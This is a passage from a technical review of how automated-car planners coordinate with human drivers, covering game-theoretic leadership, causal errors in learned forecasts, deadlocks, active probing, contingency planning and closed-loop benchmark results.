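The study did not test the plain lane change. Its two conditions differed in the automated car's reward, not in whether the car expected people to react. The results are good evidence that a car can influence drivers through its movements, at least in a simple simulator with one other driver. They can't show how much waiting the reaction model saves, or how often a car that relies on it would be wrong. On the first point, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a planner with a reaction model was more efficient than one that treated the human as a moving obstacle.

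### Who leads?

The interaction in Sadigh's planner is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The ego vehicle is always the leader. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary of the research, describes the resulting driving as more assertive and, in many settings, safer.

In the game of chicken, the outcome depends on who moves first. Yielding carries a penalty of 5 seconds for either side, and a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 for each. If the ego vehicle moves first and goes, the human compares 1,000 with 5 and yields. If the human moves first and goes, the ego vehicle yields for the same reason. The penalties are the same in both cases, so the designer decides who yields by choosing who moves first.

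A car leads only if the other driver believes it will carry on. A receding-horizon planner can abandon its move at the next replan, and normally will if the other car does not slow down. A driver who knows this has no reason to yield. In a simulator study by Trende and colleagues (2019), *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, people waiting at a stop sign chose whether to pull out into small gaps, which would force the next car to brake. Under time pressure, they accepted significantly more gaps when the next car was highly automated. Misjudging a gap in a simulator hurts nobody, but the result suggests that a driver model learned from encounters between humans may overstate how readily people yield to an automated car.

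In a hierarchical game, which car leads can depend on the situation. The game divides planning into two layers. The upper layer plans far ahead but describes each car only by a rough position and speed, and it lets both cars respond to each other at every step. It produces a table with a value for each combination of positions and speeds. The lower layer plans a detailed trajectory over the next few seconds and uses the table as its terminal cost.

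In the lane-change example, the table might show that being 5 metres ahead of the other car is worth 4 seconds more than being 5 metres behind, because drivers in the rear position usually give way. This difference favours speeding up now, even though the benefit lies beyond the lower layer's horizon. If the other driver speeds up too, the ego vehicle loses the favourable position and dropping back becomes the better plan, so nobody has to decide in advance who leads.

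The drawback is the size of the table. With 20 levels for each of five quantities, it has 3.2 million entries. A second human driver, described by two more quantities, raises that to 1.28 billion. In dense traffic, the designer therefore has to choose which one or two drivers the upper layer will consider.

Level-*k* reasoning assigns roles by how many steps ahead each driver thinks. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering anyone else's reasoning. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to level 1, and so on. In the game of chicken, the outcome depends entirely on the rule at the bottom:

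| Driver | If level 0 always goes | If level 0 always yields |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | yields | goes |
| Level 2 | goes | yields |
| Level 3 | yields | goes |

With the rule in the middle column, two level-1 drivers both yield and two level-2 drivers both go. Adding another level of reasoning doesn't help, because a level-3 driver behaves exactly like a level-1 driver. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that a level-*k* planner can make bad decisions when the other driver is not exactly one level below it.

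A related model, called the cognitive hierarchy, allows the other driver to be at any lower level and gives each level a probability. Suppose a level-2 planner in the middle column assigns a probability of 0.95 to the other driver being at level 1, and therefore yielding, and 0.05 to level 0. Going has an expected cost of 50 and yielding costs 5, so the planner yields. It goes only when the probability of level 1 exceeds 0.995. The planner updates these probabilities as it observes the other car, so it depends less on its first guess being right.

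Li and colleagues also allow for mistakes. Their modelled drivers choose each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the action's expected reward. These probabilities depend on the units of the reward. Suppose a level-2 driver is sure that the other car will yield and would save 5 seconds by going. With rewards in seconds, the driver goes with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−5</sup>), or 0.993. With rewards in minutes, the probability falls to 0.52, even though the road and the driver's preferences are the same. The scale of the reward therefore implicitly sets how predictable other drivers appear, and engineers need to fit it to data along with the weights.

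### When a planner overestimates its influence

The deterministic best response hides differences between drivers. Sadigh points out that some drivers are more aggressive than the learned model and would not brake for a merging car, and that the same person may drive differently when distracted by a phone. If 1 driver in 20 won't brake, merging ahead in the lane-change example has an expected cost of 50, compared with 4 for merging behind. A planner that uses one average driver still merges ahead. (Sadigh's later planner keeps several possible driver types in mind and can nudge towards the other lane to find out which type it has met.)

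Learning the reactions from recorded traffic can introduce another error. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 encounters between a merging car and a driver in the main lane. In 500 of them, the main-lane driver was already slowing down, perhaps to leave at the next exit. The merging drivers noticed, and 490 of them merged in front. In the other 500, the main-lane driver held their speed, and only 10 merging drivers merged in front.

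| Main-lane driver | Merging driver went | Merging driver waited |
|---|---|---|
| Was already easing off | 490 | 10 |
| Held their speed | 10 | 490 |

Of the 500 merges, 490 took place in front of a driver who was easing off. A forecasting model trained on these records will therefore estimate a 0.98 probability that the other driver eases off, given that the ego vehicle merges. With a threshold of 0.95, the planner merges. But it is treating merging as the cause of easing off, when the drivers in the records merged because the others were easing off. If the ego vehicle merged in every encounter and its merging influenced nobody, only half the drivers would ease off.

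In the notation of causal inference, the planner needs *p*(*y* | do(τ)), the forecast for when the ego vehicle carries out τ regardless of what anyone else is doing. The records give *p*(*y* | τ), the forecast for when a driver chose τ, often for a good reason. An interaction-aware planner that conditions on its own plan without making this distinction will mistake the effect of drivers' good judgement about when to choose τ for the effect of its own plan.

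Forecasting one step at a time removes much of the error:

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(\tau)) \approx \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \tau_{<t})$$

Each factor predicts the other driver's next movement from what both cars have done so far, without using the ego vehicle's later positions. In the example, the model must then rely on whether the driver is already slowing down, rather than on the ego vehicle's future merge. The remedy is incomplete if the records leave out something that both drivers saw. If a driver waved the other car in and the data contain only positions and speeds, the model may still attribute that driver's yielding to the merge, although the driver had already decided to make room.

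In simulated traffic, expecting other drivers to yield too much leads to collisions. This happened with the simpler interaction-aware planners in Mustafa and colleagues' on-ramp test and with the planner in Bouton and colleagues' experiment that assumed everyone would yield.

### How human drivers merge

Best-response planning also assumes that people adjust continuously, reacting slightly more strongly to a slightly bolder move. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals to decisions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) compares a different model with the behaviour of real drivers. Nine pairs of people drove in a shared simulator where two roads merged and neither had priority. They could accelerate and brake but not steer, and they could not see or talk to each other. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and in every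 run they would have collided if both had kept their speed. Each pair drove 11 starting situations ten times each, for a total of 990 runs.

The drivers held one level of acceleration for a while, then switched to another, rather than making constant small corrections. Their speeds therefore changed in straight lines with clear corners. Siebinga and colleagues explain this with a model in which a driver's plan and belief about where the other car will be together determine the perceived risk of collision. The driver changes the plan only when this risk rises above a personal upper limit or has stayed below a lower limit for some time.

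A driver who reacts only past a threshold is hard for a best-response planner to predict. In the one-number example, the planner predicts that the other driver will give 75 centimetres of room for every metre it takes. A driver with a threshold might not react at all to the first metre, then brake much harder than predicted at the second, so the planner's formula for small changes would be wrong on both sides of the threshold.

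The drivers also differed in how much they did to avoid a conflict. In one pair, the left driver usually slowed down while the right driver hardly reacted. A planner that learned a single reward from both would expect a moderate response from each, so it would be too bold with the right driver and too cautious with the left.

The experiment does not rule out every utility model. A person who finds constant adjustment tiring could maximise their utility by acting only now and then, and the threshold model chooses each new plan by optimising comfort and speed. The researchers fitted the model's two risk limits to the same drivers whose behaviour it then reproduced, so the close match doesn't show how well it would predict other drivers. Twenty-eight of the 990 human runs ended in a collision. That rate would be unacceptable on a real road, and it suggests that people took more risks or had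 more trouble judging distances in the simulator. The experiment also deliberately removed the priority that main-lane drivers have on a real ramp.

The drivers influenced each other, which is the clearest conflict with the leader-follower model. In a few simulated runs, the left driver sped up, then changed plan and braked. The right driver had already started braking in response to the acceleration, so both cars slowed and the left driver had to stop completely. Human pairs misread each other in similar ways, but none of their cars stopped completely. Their misunderstandings ended in either a collision or a smaller change of speed than in those simulated runs.

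### When both cars give way

Automated cars can have the same problem without any misreading if each planner expects the other car to take the gap. In the game of chicken, each planner then faces a choice between a crash and a 5-second delay, so it yields. By yielding, each makes the other's forecast wrong. If neither revises its forecast when the other car stops, both can keep waiting.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) measured a version of this in simulation. Two small powered vehicles, each with one passenger, travelled side by side along indoor corridors with cones in the way. Each vehicle's planner scored every pair of trajectories, one for each vehicle. The standard rule chose the best pair for the two vehicles together. Under an alternative rule, each planner predicted what the other vehicle would do and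 planned around that.

The alternative rule produced about five more stalls over 24 runs matched by layout and direction, or 0.21 per run (standard error 0.12). The net difference came entirely from the clockwise runs, in which stalls rose from none to 0.42 per run and progress fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Morales and Ferreri attribute this to each vehicle predicting that its partner would take the contested gap, so both held back. Five stalls are too few to give a reliable rate, and the vehicles moved more slowly than most people walk, but the result is consistent with the mechanism.

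A third rule assumed that the partner would do the worst thing possible. It reduced progress by 0.054 (standard error 0.034) and raised stalls in the anticlockwise runs from 0.08 to 0.42. A planner that assumes the worst about another vehicle can therefore stall even when that vehicle is trying to cooperate.

The standard rule avoids mutual yielding because it counts both cars' delays. In the game of chicken, the combined delay is 10 seconds if both cars yield and 5 if only one does, whichever one it is, so the rule doesn't determine which of two identical cars should yield. If yielding would delay one car by 8 seconds and the other by 5, both planners can calculate that the second car should wait. This works only if each planner has information about the other car's delay. That is reasonable to assume for two vehicles with the same software and a shared goal, but not for two unrelated vehicles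 at an intersection.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, describe a hypothetical case in which two automated cars have conflicting plans at an intersection without signals. A separate safety system in each car prevents a collision by making the car yield, and the cars then wait for each other. Two safety systems that each work correctly can therefore produce a deadlock.

Their remedy is a roadside computer that receives both cars' plans and tells one to go and the other to slow down. When they connected it to seven driving systems in simulation, the average driving score rose by 70 per cent and safety violations fell by 88 per cent. These figures cover driving overall and don't measure how many deadlocks were resolved. The method needs equipment at the intersection and cars that accept its instructions, and it can't direct human drivers.

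### Breaking the tie without a referee

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in car parks, and attributes this to their identical software. As at the four-way stop, two copies of the same planner make the same move at the same time. Improving the planner's weights can't solve this, because both cars would use the same new weights.

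A priority rule, such as giving way to the right, works when the positions differ and everybody follows it. Random delays can also break a tie, but they don't guarantee a safe result. Qi and colleagues instead let each car keep both outcomes open and decide during the encounter. Each car has an "opinion", a number *z* that is positive when it leans towards going and negative when it leans towards yielding. A minimal version for two cars is

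$$\dot z_1 = -z_1 - \tanh(a z_2), \qquad \dot z_2 = -z_2 - \tanh(a z_1)$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The first term pulls each opinion back towards neutral. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion, and the S-shaped function tanh keeps that push between −1 and 1. The parameter *a* is the attention that each car pays to the other.

Near neutral, tanh(*az*) is almost equal to *az*. Adding and subtracting the two equations then gives

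$$\frac{d}{dt}(z_1 + z_2) = -(1+a)(z_1+z_2), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(z_1 - z_2) = (a-1)(z_1 - z_2)$$

The sum measures the cars' shared inclination to go or yield. It always shrinks, so a shared inclination to yield dies out. The difference shrinks if *a* is below 1 but grows if *a* is above 1. With *a* = 2 and time in seconds, an initial difference of 0.01 grows to 1 in about five seconds, and by then one car is clearly going and the other clearly yielding. The tiny initial difference determines which car goes. On a road, sensor noise or a slightly earlier arrival would create this difference.

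The same equations handle a driver who has already decided. If the other car is clearly going, with its opinion fixed at 1, the ego vehicle's opinion settles at −0.96 and the ego vehicle yields. If the other car is clearly waiting, the ego vehicle goes. The planner therefore doesn't need to assume in advance who leads.

Since the cars do not communicate, each has to estimate the other's opinion from its movements. In three case studies, the method coordinated with every randomly chosen partner that was willing to accept one of the workable outcomes. The guarantee depends on that willingness and covers only two vehicles at a time, so it does not apply to a driver who keeps changing their mind or to a four-way stop with a car on every side. The designer also has to choose *a*. A higher value breaks the tie sooner, but a smaller error in reading the other car's movements can then determine who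 goes.

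## How can a planner find out whether another driver will give way?

A planner can treat the other driver's willingness to yield as a hidden variable and infer it from how the driver moves. If watching reveals too little, the ego vehicle can nudge, for example by moving half a metre towards the lane line, and see how the driver responds. The planner uses each response to update its belief, which is the probability it assigns to the driver giving way if the ego vehicle merged.

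### Updating the belief

Suppose the belief starts at 0.5. Drivers who would give way slow after a small nudge with probability 0.8, and other drivers slow with probability 0.1, perhaps for reasons of their own. If the driver slows, Bayes' rule changes the belief *b* to

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.05} = 0.89$$

| Response to the nudges | Belief that the driver would give way |
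|---|---|
| Slows once | 0.89 |
| Slows twice | 0.98 |
| Slows once, then holds speed | 0.64 |
| Holds speed once | 0.18 |
| Holds speed twice | 0.05 |

If the other driver slows down twice, the planner's belief that the driver will give way rises above 0.95. This is the break-even threshold for a planner on the ramp that counts the whole 50-second wait. A planner that counts only one second of waiting has a threshold of 0.999, so it would need to see the driver slow down four times.

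The calculation assumes that, for each type of driver, the second response is independent of the first. This fails if an unwilling driver slowed because of a queue ahead, since the queue will probably still be there at the second nudge. If every unwilling driver who slows once also slows again, 10 per cent of unwilling drivers slow twice, instead of 1 per cent. The belief after two slowings is then only 0.86, so the ego vehicle should keep waiting.

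Drivers can also change their minds. If 1 driver in 20 switches type each second, a belief of 0.985 about a driver's type falls to 0.936 after one second without new evidence. The planner would have to act on what it learns from its nudges almost immediately.

In an early version of this idea, Bouton and colleagues (2019) gave each simulated driver in a merging experiment a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1. A driver slows to make room if the merging car will reach the merge point in less than *c* times the driver's own arrival time. With *c* = 0.5, a driver who is 4 seconds away slows only for a car that will arrive in less than 2 seconds.

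The belief update simplified this to two possibilities, full cooperation and none. It simulated the driver's next movement under each and compared both predictions with what the driver did. Because the simulated drivers followed their formula exactly, a single observation could have moved the belief to 0 or 1. Bouton and colleagues therefore assumed prediction errors with standard deviations of 1 metre in position and 1 m/s in speed. With this noise, half a second of braking at 2 m/s² raises the belief in full cooperation from 0.5 to only about 0.63.

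In 1,000 simulated merges, a driving policy that received these beliefs collided in about 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent for a policy trained without them. A policy that received the true cooperation levels did no better than the one with beliefs. However, the belief update used the same driver formula as the simulated traffic, which a planner on a real road could not do.

### What is a nudge worth?

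Information is useful to a planner only if it could change a decision. On the ramp, with a belief of 0.5 that the other driver will give way, going has an expected cost of 500 and waiting has a cost of 50. Suppose a nudge delays the ego vehicle by 1 second. If the driver slows once, the belief rises to 0.89, but going still has an expected cost of 111, so the ego vehicle waits whatever the driver does. A planner that considers only one nudge therefore assigns it no value.

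A planner that considers two nudges can find a better plan. It nudges once, nudges again if the driver slows, and merges if the driver slows both times. Otherwise it waits for a free gap. The driver slows twice with probability 0.325, and going then has an expected cost of about 15. The whole plan has an expected cost of

$$1 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.325 \times 15.4 + 0.675 \times 50 = 40.2$$

which saves almost 10 seconds compared with waiting. After two slowings, a third nudge is just worth its cost, because a driver who holds speed this time would bring the belief back below 0.95. After three slowings, a fourth nudge is worthless, since the ego vehicle would go even if the driver did not slow.

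Some planners assign no value to nudging, however far ahead they look, because their calculations treat the uncertainty as resolving by itself. A common shortcut called QMDP treats every driver's type as known from the next step onwards. On the ramp, it therefore puts the average penalty for waiting one second at about 26. This combines 1 for the second spent waiting with a later penalty of zero if the driver is willing to give way and about 50 if not. A nudge would add a penalty to obtain information that the calculation already assumes will arrive without it. One second later the driver's type is still unknown, and the planner repeats the same calculation.

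Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) point out this missing incentive in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, but their experiment also shows that passive watching can be enough. A simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. They compared QMDP and a fuller planner, which allowed for uncertainty lasting beyond the next step, with two simple baselines. One assumed that every driver was average. It often reached the far lane but caused many unsafe situations. The other treated differences between drivers as fresh random noise at every moment, so it could not learn that a particular driver was timid. It was safe but never succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs.

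The fuller planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 per cent compared with the baselines. It outperformed QMDP only in some cases, because this task did not require the planner to sacrifice anything to test other drivers. When a driver's traits were perfectly correlated, so that their speed or following distance revealed the rest, even planning around a single best estimate of each driver worked almost as well as planning with perfect knowledge.

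Passive watching probably works less well on a dense ramp. A driver following the car ahead at a steady speed may look the same whether or not they would make room, until somebody tries to merge.

### Rewarding information

A designer can make a short-sighted planner nudge by adding a reward for information. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, did this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two driver types, entropy is 1 bit when the belief is 0.5 and zero when the planner is certain. Their reward for each step is

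$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where *H* is the entropy of the belief, *r*<sub>goal</sub> is the ordinary driving reward and λ sets the balance between them. The planner uses the best-response model to predict how each type of driver would react to a candidate plan. It then favours plans to which the types would react differently.

In the ramp example, the first nudge reduces entropy by 0.40 bits on average. A second nudge, after the driver has slowed once, reduces it by another 0.16 bits, and a third by only 0.02. If the designer values a bit at 10 seconds, the first two nudges are each worth more than the one second they take, but the third is not. If the designer values a bit at 5 seconds, the planner stops after one nudge with a belief of 0.89, which is too low to act on, so it has spent a second on information it can't use. The reward also counts information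 about drivers who don't affect the merge, unless the designer leaves them out.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner on eight people in a driving simulator. The planner had to infer whether each driver was attentive or playing a game on a phone. To find out, the automated car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them, or edged into an intersection. It identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched, and it adapted its behaviour accordingly, for example by returning to its own lane when the driver was distracted.

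This is good evidence that a movement can reveal something watching doesn't, but an attentive driver won't necessarily yield. The researchers expected attentive drivers to respond to a nudge by slowing down if they were timid and speeding up if they were aggressive. The study also measured how accurate the estimates were, not how many merges they made possible.

Later planners use more detailed beliefs about other drivers. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) calculates entropy over both a driver's intention and the ways they might carry it out. A driver who intends to yield might brake early or late, and the merging car's planner needs to determine which.

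*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) describes a planner that predicts how its own belief will change as it observes more. The planner needs no separate reward for nudging, because it nudges whenever doing so lowers the expected cost, as in the two-nudge plan above. The full calculation is intractable for most driving problems, because every possible observation leads to a different belief and a different best plan, so the method approximates it.

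*When to Probe and When to Act*, from November 2026, links the safety margin to the same uncertainty that drives the nudging. The planner tracks β = 1/(1 + variance), which approaches 1 as its estimate of the driver becomes more precise. Uncertainty widens the margin the car must keep and adds a penalty of λ(1 − β), which the planner can reduce by learning more about the driver. The paper proves that, apart from optimiser error, the planner never adds more than λ(1 − β) to its planned cost to gain information. With λ = 10, this limit falls from 5 to 2 as the variance falls from 1 to 0.25.

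The paper also compares versions of the planner in simulated merges and intersection crossings with one other driver.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Nudges, but margin does not adapt | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Nudges, and margin adapts | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The adaptive version saved more than two seconds compared with the fixed margin, but it collided slightly more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a collision. In 500 merges, the adaptive planner succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time with six collisions, while the closest competitor from another research group succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time with seven. That difference could easily be due to chance. Another limitation is that the simulated driver's type never changed during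 an encounter.

### Planning for both answers

A planner can start moving before it knows whether the other driver will give way. In contingency planning, it prepares one shared first movement and separate continuations for "yields" and "does not yield". The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) describes this as a tree with a common trunk. The controls on two branches must be identical until the planner's observations can distinguish the two futures. After that, each branch only has to be safe in its own future.

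Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres before the end of the ramp, and can merge only if the driver behind the gap makes room. With a single plan that must be safe whether or not the driver yields, the vehicle has to stop, and it can begin braking at 1.7 m/s² now. With a contingency plan, it can hold its speed for one second to see how the driver responds. If the driver makes room, the ego vehicle merges. If not, it brakes at 2.5 m/s² over the remaining 20 metres. Both branches are safe, and if half of drivers yield, the ego vehicle avoids half of the stops, but it brakes harder when the driver doesn't yield.

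The branching time is critical. If the driver's response takes two seconds to become clear, only 10 metres remain and the ego vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s². If the planner assumes that the response will become clear too late, it brakes early and loses the advantage. Zheng and colleagues report that many planners fix the branching time in advance, although newer ones adjust it while driving.

According to the review, as long as the driver could still do either, the plan has to cover both outcomes, whatever their probabilities. The review gives 0.95 as an illustrative probability at which a planner might treat the driver's choice as settled. The break-even threshold on the ramp is also 0.95, but this is a coincidence.

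In *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, Da (2022) showed how much caution comes from requiring a single plan. A typical planner produces a new ten-second trajectory ten times a second, so the car carries out only about 1 per cent of each one. Da argued that checking the rest against everything other drivers might do is unnecessarily strict, because the car will have learned more before it reaches that part.

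Da's planner prepared a trajectory for each possible future. The baseline planned one trajectory that avoided every position the other cars could reach. In 100 variations of a merge into a tight queue, each car in the queue either braked or held its speed.

| Result | One trajectory for all futures | One trajectory per future |
|---|---|---|
| Merged before the fourth car passed | 30% | 88% |
| Collided | 16% | 5% |

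The other cars followed scripts and could not react to the ego vehicle, so the gain came entirely from the ego vehicle's ability to respond to them. A planner can therefore become less conservative without assuming that it influences other drivers. The baseline was very strict, though, and the advantage over a planner that weighs futures by probability would probably be smaller. Da attributes some of the collisions to unrealistic scripts, in which one car braked and the car right behind it did not.

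The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of drivers, which limits the method. If each driver has two possible responses, three drivers produce eight combined futures, and ten produce 1,024. The safety checks also cover only the futures in the tree, so they miss a driver who slows and then closes the gap unless the tree includes a branch for that behaviour.

In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) presented a planner that estimated whether each nearby driver intended to proceed or yield. It chose among 162 trajectories that differed in when the car would begin the lane change and whether and when it would abort. In tests with recorded traffic from a US highway, it merged safely in 97.5 per cent of cases. These tests show that the planner could recognise an opening, but they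 can't show whether it could get another driver to make one, because recorded drivers don't react to the ego vehicle.

### Nudging with a learned forecast

The August 2026 planner by Mustafa and colleagues forecasts how other drivers will respond to each candidate plan, using a model learned from traffic data instead of hand-written driver types. When a candidate plan edges towards the next lane, the forecasts tend to separate into clear cases where the other driver either yields or proceeds. If yielding becomes the more likely outcome, the estimated collision risk falls, so the planner can favour edging over without a reward for gaining information.

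It completed twice as many of the adjacent-lane merges as predict-then-plan did, but its lead over the three other planners that took the ego vehicle's plan into account was smaller.

| How the planner forecasts others | Merges completed | Equivalent out of 16 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the ego vehicle's plan | 37.5% | 6 | 13.0 s |
| Given only its previous plan | 56.25% | 9 | 12.5 s |
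| One most likely response per candidate | 62.5% | 10 | 12.5 s |
| Several responses, fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 9 | 12.3 s |
| Several responses, updated probabilities | 75% | 12 | 11.8 s |

The paper reports 20 runs, but 37.5 per cent of 20 would be seven and a half merges. All five rates fit 16 runs, so four runs may be missing from the calculation. If there were 16 runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 12 merges against 6 about 7 per cent of the time. The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to show that updating the probabilities helped.

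The on-ramp test provides some further support. This planner had no collisions in 20 runs, while the other four planners all had collisions. However, 20 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate as high as 14 per cent.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning about the driver. Each candidate is a fixed sequence of controls, without separate branches for a driver who yields and one who doesn't, so the planner can respond to what it learns only when it replans. A bold candidate can therefore score well because the model predicts that boldness makes people yield, rather than because it helps the planner find out whether this driver would.

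### What a nudge costs other people

So far, the only penalty for a nudge has been one second of the ego vehicle's time. But a nudge can also make the driver behind brake, and that driver may not have intended to yield. In the ramp example, the two-nudge plan is better than waiting only if the total penalty for each nudge is less than about 7.8 seconds. With a conflict penalty of 1,000, a 1 in 100 chance that a nudge causes a conflict already adds 10 seconds. A nudge therefore has to be much safer than the merge it prepares for. By moving within its own lane or using its indicator, the ego vehicle can test whether the other driver will yield while staying out of the contested space.

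But the planner may learn less from a gentler nudge. The drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' merging experiment reacted only when the risk they perceived passed a personal limit. Such a driver might ignore a small nudge but give way to a real merge, and the planner would wrongly lower its belief that the driver will give way. If willing drivers slow with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, two slowings raise the belief from 0.5 to only 0.90.

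A nudge can mislead other people because they can't see the reason for it. A driver may take it as the start of a merge and brake to make room. If the ego vehicle then moves back to gather more evidence, the driver has slowed for nothing and may be less willing to slow again. The family at the kerb had a similar problem when the automated car stopped for them and then started to move.

Sadigh and colleagues warn that probing could make a defensive driver more aggressive, and they did not test whether people would accept it. A driver who recognises the probe as a test and knows the car will back off has a reason to ignore it. Drivers who would otherwise give way would then slow less often than in the planner's training data, so a failure to slow would be weaker evidence that a driver would not give way.

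## Which planners yield and which assert in closed-loop tests?

In closed-loop tests, where the planner's actions affect the rest of the simulation, rule-based planners such as PDM-Closed mostly wait, while policies trained by self-play mostly go. Self-play is reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of the policy. Both kinds of planner aim for a high score or reward, but they differ in the manoeuvres they can choose, the forecasts they use and the penalty for a crash. Some of the apparent difference in behaviour comes from how the benchmarks measure it.

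### Two sets of scenes and eight kinds of traffic

The main experiment is BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026. Its scenes start from recorded traffic in US cities. It has two sets of 1,000 scenes, one sampled at random and the other chosen for the most interaction. The interaction ranking depends mainly on how many road users' paths cross the ego vehicle's and how long the ego vehicle spends close to a collision. A scene counts half as much in this ranking if the ego vehicle can reach its goal without a turn or a lane change, so the interactive set favours scenes that need one.

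One planner drives the ego vehicle, and a traffic model drives the other cars. There are eight kinds of traffic:

- IDM cars
- copies of a self-play policy
- cautious, normal and aggressive versions of a second self-play policy, and a mixture of the three
- SMART, a model that learned from recorded human driving
- a replay of the recording

The score for a scene is

$$(1-\text{collision})\,(1-\text{off-road})\,(\text{goal}) \times (0.2\,\text{comfort} + 0.5\,\text{alignment} + 0.3\,\text{centring})$$

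The first three terms are each 0 or 1, and only at-fault collisions count. The last two measure how well the car follows the direction of its lane and stays in the middle. A car that waits until the scene is over scores zero, the same as a car that causes a crash. Under the *NAVSIM* formula, a waiting car still gets more than half the score.

| In IDM traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
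| Interactive scenes: score | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| Reached the goal | 24.8% | 80.2% |
| At-fault collisions | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Random scenes: score | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Reached the goal | 67.7% | 92.2% |
| At-fault collisions | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The ranking reverses between the two sets in all eight kinds of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that cautious driving is enough for routine scenes, where assertiveness brings no advantage. However, the rows below the scores suggest that the self-play policy lost the random scenes because of its ride quality. Even in those scenes, it reached the goal far more often than PDM-Closed, with almost the same rate of at-fault collisions. But in the scenes it completed, it earned about 64 per cent of the points for comfort and lane-keeping, while PDM-Closed earned about 94 per cent. With equally smooth driving, the self-play policy would have scored higher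 on both sets.

Dividing collisions by goals reached also changes the safety comparison. In the interactive scenes, PDM-Closed caused 6.9 collisions per 100 goals reached, and the self-play policy caused 5.0. In SMART traffic, which came closest to human driving in the benchmark's realism test, PDM-Closed had the lower rate, at 3.2 compared with 5.6 for the self-play policy. The PDM-Closed rates are based on only 17 and 10 collisions.

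BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't show how either planner would behave at a four-way stop.

### Why PDM-Closed doesn't arrive

In about 73 per cent of the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, PDM-Closed stayed on the road and caused no collision but did not reach the goal. Much of this happened because it cannot change lanes to reach a goal, not because it yielded.

The results in other traffic limit this explanation. PDM-Closed reached 35.2 per cent of the same goals among aggressive drivers, so at least that share doesn't require a lane change. It reached 24.8 per cent in IDM traffic and 17.2 per cent among cautious drivers. Its list of manoeuvres was the same each time, so the drop of 18 percentage points between aggressive and cautious traffic must come from the other drivers. Some of the cautious cars were probably just driving slowly ahead of it. Distelzweig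 and colleagues also describe yielding cars that block the ego vehicle, which resembles what happens when two planners both yield because each expects the other to go.

### Why the self-play policy goes

The self-play policy's training reward helps explain its assertiveness. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. A collision costs 0.5 points plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed, so a crash at 10 m/s costs 1.5. If the only alternative is to miss the goal altogether, going is worthwhile when

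$$q \times 1 - (1-q) \times 1.5 > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.6$$

where *q* is the probability of getting through. The ramp planner with a crash penalty of 1,000 seconds needed at least 0.95. The same rule therefore makes one planner wait and the other go, because the weights differ. (If waiting only delays the goal, the self-play policy's threshold is higher.)

The other influence is the company it learned in. The table gives at-fault collisions in the interactive scenes.

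| Other traffic | Self-play policy | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 3.1% |

The self-play policy reached 97 per cent of its goals among its own copies and hardly ever caused a collision. It collided about 7 to 42 times as often among unfamiliar drivers, except for the aggressive drivers, with whom its collision rate was 0.9 per cent. The replay figure overstates the danger because recorded cars don't react to the ego vehicle. IDM and SMART cars do react, but the collision rate among them was still eight or nine times as high as among copies. An assertive move can be aggressive among drivers that, unlike the copies, haven't learned to make room for it.

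More training did not steadily reduce the self-play policy's collisions with IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions saved at intervals during 100 billion steps of driving. Collisions with copies of itself stayed close to zero, while collisions with IDM cars stayed about ten times as high. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern that a self-play policy may be unable to coordinate safely with human drivers. To address this, it adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human data.

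### GigaFlow and an attempt to reproduce it

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) presented GigaFlow, the best-known self-play experiment in driving. The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also outperformed earlier planners in tests with recorded human drivers, although it was trained without human data.

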